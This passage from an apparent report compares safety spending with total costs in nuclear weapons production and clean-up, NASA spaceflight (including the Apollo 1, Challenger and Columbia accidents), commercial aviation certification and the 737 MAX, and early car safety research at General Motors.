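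The latest official figure is the department's environmental liability, the amount it expects to pay for future clean-up and disposal. This was $538.6 billion in 2025 dollars on 30 September 2025. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1996 and 2025, so the $409 billion cost of production is about $820 billion in 2025 dollars. The remaining clean-up alone would therefore cost about 66% as much as production did.

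A full comparison must also include past clean-up spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the clean-up office had spent about $170 billion between 1989 and about 2018. The department's accounts show $7.4 billion of clean-up costs in 2025. Seven more years at that rate would bring past spending to roughly $220 billion, and the total to about $760 billion.

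| What counts as clean-up | Clean-up | Production | Clean-up per dollar of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent by the end of 1996 (1996 dollars) | $46 billion | $409 billion | 11 cents |
| Past and future costs, as estimated in 1998 (1996 dollars) | $366 billion | $409 billion | 89 cents |
| Remaining liability in 2025 (2025 dollars) | $539 billion | $820 billion | 66 cents |
| Remaining liability plus past spending | $760 billion | $820 billion | 93 cents |

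The last row understates the cost of clean-up because it doesn't adjust past spending for inflation. With that adjustment, clean-up would probably cost about as much as production, or slightly more.

GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, published in October 2026, says that the remaining clean-up could last until 2100 and cost up to $840 billion. A month later, GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* gave a range of $641 billion to $840 billion. At the upper end, the remaining work alone would cost more than building the weapons did. But the two costs are not directly comparable if the clean-up estimates include future inflation, because the production costs are in 2025 dollars.

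### How much of the bill is a deferred safety cost

The ratio of about one to one is only a rough guide to what neglect cost. The Department of Energy's liability covers waste from civilian nuclear research as well as from weapons. Even a very careful producer of plutonium would also have had radioactive waste to dispose of and old reactors to take apart, and none of these estimates separates such unavoidable costs from the deferred safety cost.

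How the government runs the cleanup today also adds to the cost. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) estimates that the department could save up to $210 billion by mixing some of Hanford's less radioactive waste into grout, a cement-like material. GAO also blames disputes between the department and state regulators for delays and higher costs. Overruns caused by disputes in the 2020s are weak evidence of how much the government would have saved by building better tanks in the 1940s.

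Other problems make the estimate too low. The liability covers monitoring, but not cleanup, of sites where no workable cleanup method exists yet. It also leaves out some monitoring after 2100. The department's auditors did not fully accept its estimates for four sites or facilities, including Hanford.

*Atomic Audit* puts compensation at $2.1 billion, only about half a cent for every dollar spent on production. By early 1998 the government had paid $225 million to some 2,700 people under its radiation compensation law, an average of about $83,000 each. Congress created a larger programme for weapons workers in 2000, so total compensation is now higher.

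However, compensation is a poor measure of the harm. About 600,000 people worked in weapons facilities, and Schwartz writes that some received unnecessarily high doses of radiation. The Department of Energy spent millions of dollars on lawyers to avoid paying sick workers' claims. Uranium miners, many of them Navajo, developed lung cancer after working without ventilation or protective equipment. Much of the harm from poor safety fell on these people and their families and does not appear in any government budget.

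### Why a share from the build years would mislead

US warhead production peaked in 1960, at 7,178. Hanford's tanks already held waste from the programme, but the cost of dealing with it did not appear in the accounts for decades. An estimate of the programme's safety share made in 1960 would therefore probably have included little spending on waste and clean-up, and might have made nuclear weapons look cheap to produce safely.

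Better bookkeeping would have helped only if officials had reported the dangers honestly. Several facilities kept no consistent records of workers' radiation exposure, and officials at at least one plant entered false readings. According to Schwartz, the AEC and the Department of Energy also lied to workers and the public about the dangers. Without reliable records, an outsider could not tell whether safety spending was low because the work was safe or because nobody was dealing with the risks.

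In 1998 about $5.9 billion of the $35.1 billion US nuclear weapons budget, or 17%, went to dealing with the legacy of the Cold War, nearly all of it to waste and clean-up. The Department of Energy spent more on this than on maintaining its warheads. By then the country had stopped producing new weapons, so the 17% mostly reflected the cost of past decisions.

Counting the future clean-up bill as safety spending would misleadingly make it appear that almost half the money had gone to safety, because waste and clean-up make up 47% of the combined cost of production and clean-up ($366 billion of $775 billion). The 11 cents spent on clean-up per dollar of production by 1996 leaves out worker protection and safer warhead designs, so it is not a safety share either. The published accounts give an estimate of the clean-up bill but no figure for what the government spent on prevention during the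 build years.

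## Crewed spaceflight

NASA, the US space agency, has long employed staff for "safety, reliability and quality assurance", so its safety effort is easier to count than that of the nuclear weapons programme. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), safety staff look for hazards and plan how to prevent accidents, reliability staff work out how each part might fail, and quality staff check that the work meets the required standard.

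Nearly all of this spending is on testing and assurance, but only some of it protects people. NASA ranked Space Shuttle parts by whether their failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, or would only end the mission. The same staff dealt with both kinds of parts. NASA's totals also include uncrewed spacecraft such as space telescopes, but leave out most of the protective features engineers built into the spacecraft.

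### How Apollo paid for safety

The Apollo programme, which landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, cost about $25 billion. Most of its safety spending was part of the cost of designing, building and testing the spacecraft and rockets.

Engineers relied heavily on redundancy. The Apollo spacecraft, for example, had three fuel cells to make electricity and two separate sets of thrusters to steer the capsule during reentry. The engine that lifted astronauts off the Moon had no backup, so its designers made it very simple, with no pumps and with propellants that ignited on contact. Of these features, only the second set of thrusters would be included in a safety budget.

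The cost of testing is just as hard to divide between safety and other purposes. Engineers had usually flown a new rocket one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programme, decided that the Saturn V Moon rocket would fly with every stage working from its first launch. This "all-up" testing saved time and money, but it made sense only if engineers had first tested the stages thoroughly on the ground. The first launch succeeded in November 1967, and astronauts flew on the third in December 1968.

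Ground tests protected the astronauts, but NASA would have needed most of these tests just to reach the Moon. Apollo's safety share would be very high if they all counted as safety spending, but excluding them all would ignore one of the main ways NASA found dangerous faults.

Inspection is easier to measure, at least by number of staff. NASA had roughly 1,700 civil servants in safety, reliability and quality assurance in 1970, or about 5% of its workforce. This estimate comes from figures Congress collected after the Challenger accident.

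### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. They were sealed in a cabin of pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. Because the rocket contained no fuel, NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, and no rescue team was standing by.

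Engineers then designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced many flammable materials, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire. The delay was probably expensive, since NASA and its contractors still had to pay their staff. Like the nuclear retrofits, this spending was partly the cost of safety work that had been put off.

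Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans and warn its head about hazards. The panel had at most nine members, up to four of them from NASA, so spending on this oversight was tiny. According to the Rogers Commission, the panel never examined the details of the booster joint whose failure later destroyed Challenger.

### Staff cuts before Challenger

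By 1986 NASA had about 500 professional civil servants in safety, reliability and quality assurance. That was 71% fewer than in 1970, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), which implies roughly 1,700 in 1970. NASA's total workforce fell by 39%, from about 36,000 to 22,000, so the share working in safety fell from about 5% to 2.3%. The committee did not say when NASA had 36,000 employees, and if the agency was already smaller by 1970, the earlier share was higher than 5%.

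At a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hubble Space Telescope and the Space Shuttle Problems* (1990), Senator Al Gore cited NASA figures showing almost the same fall. Quality assurance staff dropped by 70% between 1970 and 1985, and by 87% at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Shuttle's boosters.

NASA headquarters had very little capacity left for safety work. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, which together made up about a third of one full-time job.

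These figures probably exaggerate the decline in the total effort. NASA told the House Committee on Science and Technology that it had ended some in-house programmes and moved some of the work to other offices. Defence Department inspectors and contractors did more of the checking. At Rocketdyne, which made the Shuttle's main engines, quality staff had grown to nearly 40% of the manufacturing staff. The share was 2.3% among NASA's civil servants, who worked on the same vehicle.

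Contractors' inspectors are only a partial substitute for government staff, because their employer is also under pressure to deliver on time. NASA said its review had found no missed quality check that might have contributed to the accident. The committee rejected this claim. A quality representative at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had signed off on booster-seal temperature tests that nobody had carried out.

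### Why nobody stopped the launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's two boosters. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right-hand booster. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

NASA had plenty of warning before the Challenger accident. In the first nine Shuttle flights, engineers found only one problem with the O-rings in this type of joint. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had such problems. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, later said that his staff had not assembled the figures properly and that, when this is done, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

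One safety check probably made the O-rings less safe. Technicians doubled the air pressure they used to test the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. The Rogers Commission concluded that these holes had probably given hot gas a path to the rings.

The commission thought a properly staffed safety organisation might have prevented the accident. It also found faults that had little to do with the number of staff. Safety offices at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centres to report many safety problems to the Shuttle programme's managers. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold in a conference call with Marshall, but nobody had invited a safety representative.

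The House Committee on Science and Technology put more of the blame on technical judgement. In August 1985 Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the history of O-ring damage, and the director of reliability and quality assurance from the chief engineer's office attended. Thiokol advised that the Shuttle was safe to fly while engineers worked on a better joint, and nobody at the meeting proposed grounding it. NASA kept flying the Shuttle and chose a 27-month repair programme.

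This is fairly strong evidence against a purely financial explanation. The people at the meeting could see the history of the problem, though it is less clear that they understood the effect of temperature. A larger safety staff might have noticed the trend earlier or asked for more tests, but someone would still have had to persuade managers to stop the flights.

Managers also had financial reasons to keep flying, which the share of spending on safety would not capture. The contract for preparing Shuttles between flights offered a fee of up to 14% of its value for low costs and for safe launches and landings. A separate award, worth at most 1%, let NASA reward the contractor's safety record, among other things. Thiokol stood to receive roughly $75 million under a contract that paid it for keeping costs down, although NASA could impose penalties for late deliveries or for an accident caused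 by a booster.

### The safety budget after Challenger

NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 and gave its centres more money for safety work. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) has the best figures on later spending. NASA planned to spend more than $500 million on safety, reliability and quality in fiscal 1990, mostly on contractors' checks of their own products. The safety organisations at NASA's centres received about $124 million. GAO put NASA's research and development budget at $12.3 billion.

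| What was counted | Divided by | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 safety, reliability and quality civil servants | About 36,000 NASA staff | 1970 | About 5% |
| About 500 safety, reliability and quality civil servants | 22,000 NASA staff | 1986 | 2.3% |
| More than $500 million for safety, reliability and quality | $12.3 billion R&D budget | Fiscal 1990 | About 4% |
| $124 million for the centres' safety organisations | $12.3 billion R&D budget | Fiscal 1990 | 1% |

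The 1990 figures are for spending, so they don't show whether safety's share of the staff recovered after Challenger. The 4% figure is still the most useful one for testing and assurance because it includes contractors, but it leaves out the cost of redundant equipment and probably most ground testing.

More than 90% of the money for the NASA centres' safety organisations came from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center objected in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity." Johnson officials said the managers of the planned space station had given safety work too little money and then refused a request for more.

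GAO wanted the headquarters safety office to control the money. NASA replied that project managers would then take less responsibility for safety, and that competing for funds made safety staff justify their priorities. Safety managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center, which mainly builds scientific spacecraft, said that project funding had caused them no trouble. GAO found no case where this funding arrangement had made safety work less effective, but still saw a risk. Moving the $124 million to the headquarters office would have made safety staff more independent but left their share of the budget at 1%.

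In fiscal 2024, Congress gave $3.1 billion of NASA's $24.9 billion budget, or about 13%, to an account called "Safety, Security and Mission Services". Most of that money pays for running NASA's centres, including their computing and administration. Safety and mission assurance is only a small part of the account, so its share of the agency's budget is far below 13%.

Failing to fix the O-rings was expensive as well as deadly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) cites an estimate that recovering from the Challenger accident cost the country $12 billion, including a replacement Shuttle. That would have paid for about 24 years of safety, reliability and quality work at the 1990 level of spending. The $12 billion is mostly a deferred safety cost, so it doesn't belong in NASA's safety share.

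### Cuts before Columbia

By 1991 some people thought NASA had overreacted to Challenger and that layers of inspection had bloated its safety programme. The agency set out to cut Shuttle costs by 3–5% a year, and the cuts continued for most of the decade as it tried to build a space station on a flat budget. The Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the ten years before 2003, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole.

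| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA civil servants | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractors | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's workforce figures cover everyone who worked on the Shuttle, so they don't show the share devoted to safety. They suggest that NASA became less able to oversee its contractors, since the number of contractor workers per civil servant rose from about seven in 1993 to nine in 2002.

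In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It advised NASA to reduce its oversight of contractors and its safety, reliability and quality work, and said this would not make flights less safe.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that the cuts would remove an important check. NASA had traditionally used both a government and a contractor team of engineers to prepare each Shuttle, so that each team could catch the other's mistakes.

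NASA accepted the Kraft committee's advice and in 1996 gave most of the work of operating the Shuttle to a single company, United Space Alliance. The company could keep 35% of any savings it made, but it had to meet safety requirements before it could earn any performance fee. By early 2000, NASA's leaders had decided that the staff cuts had gone too far, and they began hiring again.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the Shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as the Shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

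### How much money explains

Both Shuttle accidents followed large cuts in staff, but two accidents are too few to show whether the risk rose as staffing fell. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, estimated that a Shuttle flight had a 97–99% chance of success. If the risk of losing the vehicle had always been 2% per flight, there would have been a 40% chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights and a 17% chance of no loss in the next 87. Neither result would be very surprising, so the record is compatible with a constant risk.

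NASA lost Shuttles less often after Challenger, although the workforce was shrinking during most of the later flights. It lost one Shuttle in the 25 flights up to and including Challenger, and one in the next 88. The redesign of the boosters after Challenger may explain some of this improvement.

Apollo 1 also weakens the argument that low safety staffing causes accidents. The fire happened when NASA was near its largest size, and the Rogers Commission later noted that the lunar programme had an extensive safety organisation. More inspectors would have helped only if one of them had recognised that a launch rehearsal with an unfuelled rocket could be deadly.

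The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave money a larger role than the House committee had after Challenger. The board concluded that budget cuts had left the safety system without enough resources, staff, independence or authority. But it also found that safety staff often accepted serious risks without proper analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. It considered NASA's culture as important a cause of the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing.

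Culture is much harder to measure than staffing. In 1996 GAO found that Shuttle managers encouraged their staff to raise safety concerns, although the managers disagreed about which issues to discuss in detail before a launch. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board concluded that this was untrue in practice.

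The staff cuts probably made both accidents more likely, because fewer people had time to study warning signs or challenge contractors. It is much less likely that restoring the lost jobs would have prevented either one. The O-ring data and the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing already existed, and acting on them required managers to accept a delay or doubt their own judgement.

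## Commercial aviation

Commercial aviation has a reputation for spending heavily on safety. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA pay for public research, and the FAA also pays for most of the oversight. Manufacturers pay to show that a new airliner is safe enough to carry passengers. Government budgets show the safety share of spending on research and oversight, but manufacturers' spending is much harder to measure. None of these figures include what airlines spend on maintenance and pilot training.

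### Research at the FAA

The FAA regulates civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Since fiscal 2019, the law has required that at least 70% of its main research account go to safety. GAO's *Aviation Research and Development* (2025) found that the FAA reported meeting this requirement every year up to 2024, with shares between 71% and 79%.

These shares are very high, but the FAA decided what to count. Until February 2025 it had no written definition of a safety project, and its officials relied on their own judgement. In fiscal 2024 they counted grants for training pilots and mechanics ($20 million), research on the pilot shortage ($5 million) and research on making aircraft accessible to wheelchair users ($2 million). They also counted a quarter of a $68 million programme for quieter and more efficient aircraft, without analysing its projects in detail.

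| What counts as safety research, fiscal 2024 | Amount | Share of the $280 million account |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the FAA counted | $208 million | 74% |
| The same, without training grants, pilot shortage and accessibility | $181 million | 65% |
| The same, also without the quieter-aircraft programme | $164 million | 59% |

The two lower figures would both fall below the legal minimum. They slightly understate safety research, because a shortage of trained mechanics can be dangerous, and one accessibility project studies how disabled passengers can escape in an emergency. But these four programmes account for about $37 million of the $57 million rise in the FAA's reported safety research between 2019 and 2024.

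The 70% rule also applies only to an account that holds about 45% of the FAA's R&D money. The FAA counted about $1.02 billion as safety research over the six years, or 34% of its total R&D spending of roughly $3 billion. The true share is probably higher because the other accounts also pay for some safety work, for example at airports.

The safety share in older figures also depends on what is counted. Stefani (2000), in *Improving Aviation Safety, Efficiency, and Security*, told Congress that the FAA had requested $184 million for its research account in fiscal 2001, including $49.4 million (27%) for aircraft safety. The FAA requested another $614 million from a different account for development work, mainly on air traffic control, so aircraft safety was only about 6% of the combined request. The FAA now also counts research on weather, medicine and human factors (how people use equipment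 and make mistakes with it) as safety research. Including those categories would have raised the 2001 share of the research account from 27% to 55%, so much of the apparent rise since then comes from the broader definition.

Nearly half of the aircraft safety money in 2001 was for research on ageing aircraft. The FAA started this programme after the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 failed in flight in 1988 because of corrosion and weakened joints. Researchers concentrated on the same kind of damage for the next decade. In fiscal 2000 only 6% of the programme's money went to wiring, hydraulics and other systems, although a White House commission had asked for more work on them in 1997.

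The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* proposes cutting the agency's research account from $290 million to $165 million and focusing it on safety. The safety share might therefore rise, but even if the whole account went to safety, the FAA would spend about a fifth less on safety research than it reported for 2024.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Program

In February 1997 the same White House commission, under Vice President Al Gore, set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal aviation accidents by 80% within ten years. NASA committed $500 million over five years toward this goal, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Impact of the Termination of NASA’s High Speed Research Program*. FlightGlobal reported that NASA would take the money from aviation research it considered less important, so safety's share would rise without any increase in total spending.

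NASA began redirecting research toward safety in fiscal 1998 and set up its Aviation Safety Program in fiscal 2000. Its researchers worked on cockpit displays that show the ground in darkness or cloud, ways to detect turbulence, and aircraft structures that protect people better in a crash.

Estimates of the programme's size depend on what they count. Stefani gives a planned budget of $70 million for fiscal 2001. The Office of Science and Technology Policy puts NASA's aviation safety research that year at $134 million, because it also counts staff and related basic research. For fiscal 2003, the National Academies' *Assessment of the Aviation Safety Program* gives a full cost of $156 million, of which only about $53 million was available for contracts, grants and other purchases.

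The National Research Council's *Advancing Aeronautical Safety* (2010) puts NASA's aviation safety programme at about 12% of the agency's aeronautics budget, or $60.1 million of $507 million in fiscal 2010. This is a lower limit on the safety share, since NASA's other aeronautics programmes also did some safety research. The share is far below the FAA's 74% mostly because the two agencies have different jobs. NASA's aeronautics researchers also try to make aircraft faster, quieter and more efficient, while much of the FAA's research supports its work as a regulator.

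The National Academies' reviewers thought the programme's technical work was very good, but found that NASA was neglecting basic research and duplicating some products that companies had already developed. NASA was also losing senior specialists in human factors, which was a serious weakness because human error plays a part in 60–80% of aviation accidents (Shin, 2000, *The NASA Aviation Safety Program*).

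### The cost of oversight

The FAA office that certifies aircraft and inspects airlines and manufacturers received $1.80 billion in fiscal 2026, or 8% of the agency's regular budget of $22.58 billion. Its share was 8.7% in 2025, but the FAA reorganised its offices in 2026, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

Air traffic control takes a much larger part of the budget. Controllers prevent collisions, but they also keep traffic moving. Counting the air traffic organisation's full $9.05 billion as safety spending would raise the share from 8% to 48%. The 8% is the better measure of oversight because controllers provide a service to airlines and mostly don't oversee them.

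Even so, the 8% leaves out some safety work. The FAA authorises some employees of manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, and the manufacturers pay their salaries.

### Certifying an airliner

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer has to show the FAA that the design meets the safety rules. Engineers first calculate the loads on the structure, list the ways each system could fail, and work out what each failure would cause. On the ground, they bend a complete airframe with loads greater than any they expect in service, and apply smaller loads many thousands of times to look for fatigue. Test pilots then fly the aircraft to the limits of its permitted speed and altitude and practise emergencies such as an engine failure.

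The strictest rules apply to failures that could destroy the aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that no single fault can cause such a failure, and that its probability is no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Flight tests can't directly demonstrate so low a probability, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. A magazine from the engineering software company Siemens reports that the tests of the 787-10, a longer version of an existing Boeing airliner, took 900 hours.

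Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often failures would coincide. Suppose each of two systems has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The calculation is badly wrong if one event, such as a fire, can disable both systems, so engineers also have to look for shared causes.

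This method doesn't work well for software, which doesn't wear out and so has no failure rate of the usual kind. Regulators instead look at how carefully developers wrote and checked it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the international standard, DO-178C, which has five levels of assurance, from A for the most critical software to E for systems such as passenger entertainment.

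### What certification costs

Published estimates of certification's share of development cost are weak. Siemens puts the cost of certifying a commercial aircraft at more than $100 million. A large new airliner can cost more than $10 billion to develop, and $100 million would be under 1% of that. But the magazine article that gives Siemens's estimate does not explain what it covers, and Siemens sells software to aircraft manufacturers. The Computational Design Lab's *Unit cost* puts flight-test operations at 0.7% of fixed development cost in a worked example for a small aircraft. That percentage can't be applied to an airliner, and it leaves out analysis and ground tests.

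Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, had better data on military aircraft. *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (Fox, Boito et al., 2004) found that testing's share of development cost had not changed markedly as aircraft became more complex. However, the cost data are in a separate supplement that only authorised government staff can see.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a software-checking tool, puts the cost of certifying the software in a complex flight system at level A at $25 million or more, over at least five years. Developers working at this level produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at about $100 a line. That price includes writing the code as well as checking it.

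As with Apollo's ground tests, safety costs are hard to separate from other costs. Pilots can measure fuel consumption and check handling on the same test flight, and engineers use the same calculations to confirm that a wing is strong enough and to find where they can save weight. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that software assurance is part of planning, development, verification and quality control.

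A manufacturer can spend less on certification without making its aircraft less safe. Airbus replaced some of its software tests with mathematical proofs that the code meets its requirements. Airbus has not published its savings, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30–50%. If the proofs are as thorough as the tests they replaced, the share of Airbus's spending that goes to safety would have fallen without loss of safety.

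### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an older airliner. This saved money on certification, because Boeing could concentrate on what had changed. It also helped sales, since Boeing could promise airlines that their 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training.

The MAX's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air. CBS News, summarising a congressional investigation, reported that one Boeing employee questioned the use of a single sensor and an engineer asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing either dismissed such questions or failed to investigate them thoroughly.

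Using both sensors would probably have cost little, but simulator training was a bigger financial risk. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required such training, according to the investigators' findings quoted by AirInsight. CBS News puts the possible cost at up to $400 million. The investigators concluded that Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because doing so might have led to closer scrutiny and a training requirement. Boeing also got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

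Oversight of the 737 MAX also failed. According to HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures*, four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew that a pilot had reacted too slowly in a test. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

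The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Two crashes followed, killing 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. In January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion, mainly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. That is at least 45 times the $400 million at stake in the Southwest contract. The bargain probably looked less bad in advance than this ratio suggests, because simulator training might also have lost Boeing sales to other airlines.

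The money Boeing saved on the 737 MAX would hardly have changed the share of its spending that went to safety. A discount to Southwest would have reduced revenue, not added to safety spending, and a second sensor input would have been a tiny part of the development budget. Some of the people involved already knew about the problem, as with the Shuttle's O-rings, so a larger safety budget would not necessarily have prevented the crashes.

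### Why fatal accidents became rarer

By about 2010, large US airlines had roughly 0.1 fatal accidents per million flight hours, according to the National Research Council. The rate had been three to four times higher 25 years earlier, and total hours flown had more than doubled since then.

Federal spending on safety research grew during part of this period. NASA's spending more than doubled in the few years after the Gore commission, and the FAA's spending on aircraft safety research rose from $34.9 million in fiscal 1999 to $44.5 million in 2000. But this research can explain only part of the fall in accidents, because NASA's programme generally took new technology only as far as a prototype, and manufacturers and airlines then needed time to bring it into service.

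NASA's and the FAA's research also covered private flying, where the fatal accident rate fell by only about a quarter over the same 25 years, to between 10 and 15 per million flight hours. This suggests that much of the airlines' improvement came from things private pilots often lack, such as professional training, better equipment and closer oversight.

A single year's results are weak evidence of the effect of spending. Defense Daily's *To make an intractable problem go away* reports that US airlines had two fatal accidents in fiscal 2004, when the FAA's target allowed three. FAA officials called it the safest year ever for airline travel. But even if the underlying rate had been three fatal accidents a year, the chance of two or fewer would have been 42%.

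Learning from past crashes probably did a great deal to make commercial flying safer. In the Safer Skies project, the FAA and the industry studied the causes of earlier accidents to choose safety measures. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the project addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. One was pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, which accounted for over 30% of fatal accidents worldwide. Airlines installed equipment that warns pilots about terrain ahead. They also benefited from more reliable engines and better flight simulators.

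Airlines and manufacturers also had commercial reasons to spend more on safety than the rules required. Shin warned in 2000 that the worldwide rate of major accidents had barely changed in two decades. If it stayed the same while air travel doubled or tripled, there would be 50 or more major accidents a year by 2017, and passengers might lose confidence in flying. At Boeing, however, the pressure to sell the MAX outweighed these reasons.

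## Cars

In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968. Spending figures from before 1966 mostly cover research, while those from after 1968 cover equipment in the cars.

The University of Delaware Library cites an estimate that car accidents killed 49,000 people in 1965 and cost $8.5 billion in damage, lost wages and medical care.

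### Safety research before 1966

The best-known figures come from *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), by the lawyer Ralph Nader. By his figures, carmakers spent about 23 cents per car on safety research, while yearly styling changes added about $700 to the price of a car, roughly 3,000 times as much.

The $700 and the 23 cents measure different things. The $700 probably comes from a 1962 study by the economists Franklin Fisher, Zvi Griliches and Carl Kaysen, which estimated how much changes to car models since 1949 had cost buyers. Those changes included larger bodies, stronger engines and automatic transmissions, so only part of the $700 was for styling. The $700 is also part of the price of each car, whereas the 23 cents is a research budget divided by the number of cars sold.

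Nader's figure of 23 cents per car also depends on what counts as safety research. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, Senator Robert Kennedy attacked the industry for spending only $8 million in 1965 on studies of how to build a safe car. US dealers sold about 9.9 million cars that year, so this would be about 81 cents per car, or three and a half times Nader's figure. The magazine pointed out that the government was planning to spend considerably less on a similar project, but that is a weak defence because the government wasn't selling the cars.

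### General Motors at the Senate hearings

In March 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on traffic safety. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) says Ralph Nader was its unpaid consultant. Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors (GM), and James Roche, its president, appeared on 13 July with statements titled *General Motors contributions to automotive safety*.

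Kennedy asked how much GM spent on safety research and how much profit it had made the year before. The answers were about $1.25 million and $1.7 billion, or about 7 cents of safety research for every $100 of profit. Kennedy remarked that 1% of the profit would have been $17 million.

Donner objected that the $1.25 million covered only one facet of GM's safety work. This was reasonable, since engineers who tested brakes or strengthened door latches were also working on safety.

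Profit is also a poor denominator, because it is what remains after a company has paid its costs. If GM's profit had halved, the same research spending would have been twice as large a share of it. Sales are a better denominator. GM reported worldwide sales of $16.5 billion and almost 6 million vehicles for 1963, the year before the one Kennedy asked about.

| What was counted | Divided by | Result |
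|---|---|---|
| GM's safety research, $1.25 million | GM's profit, $1.7 billion | 0.07% |
| GM's safety research, $1.25 million | GM's 1963 sales, $16.5 billion | 0.008% |
| GM's safety research, $1.25 million | Vehicles GM sold in 1963, 5.97 million | 21 cents per vehicle |
| The industry's safe-car studies, $8 million | Cars sold in the US in 1965, 9.86 million | 81 cents per car |

GM's 21 cents per vehicle is close to Nader's 23 cents for the industry, which suggests both figures cover a similar, narrow kind of research. Even if GM's true research spending was ten times higher, it would still have been less than 0.1% of sales.

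The hearing also raised doubts about how closely GM's leaders followed safety research. Time reported that none of the GM executives there had seen a Cornell University survey that rated the company's door hinges worse than others. Kennedy asked Donner how he could come before the committee without knowing about it.

### Whether buyers wanted safer cars

In testimony that the Cry Wolf Project quotes, Donner said that devices such as seat belts had to be optional until a very high proportion of customers chose them, unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard. Automotive Fleet wrote that the public did not want a safe car, because safety was not a status symbol.

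Others in the industry disagreed. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reports that Roy Abernethy, president of American Motors, wanted carmakers to do more "force-feeding" of safety features. The federal government, which bought 60,000 cars a year, was already doing this as a customer. It ordered 17 safety features for its 1966 models, and the industry adopted about six of them.

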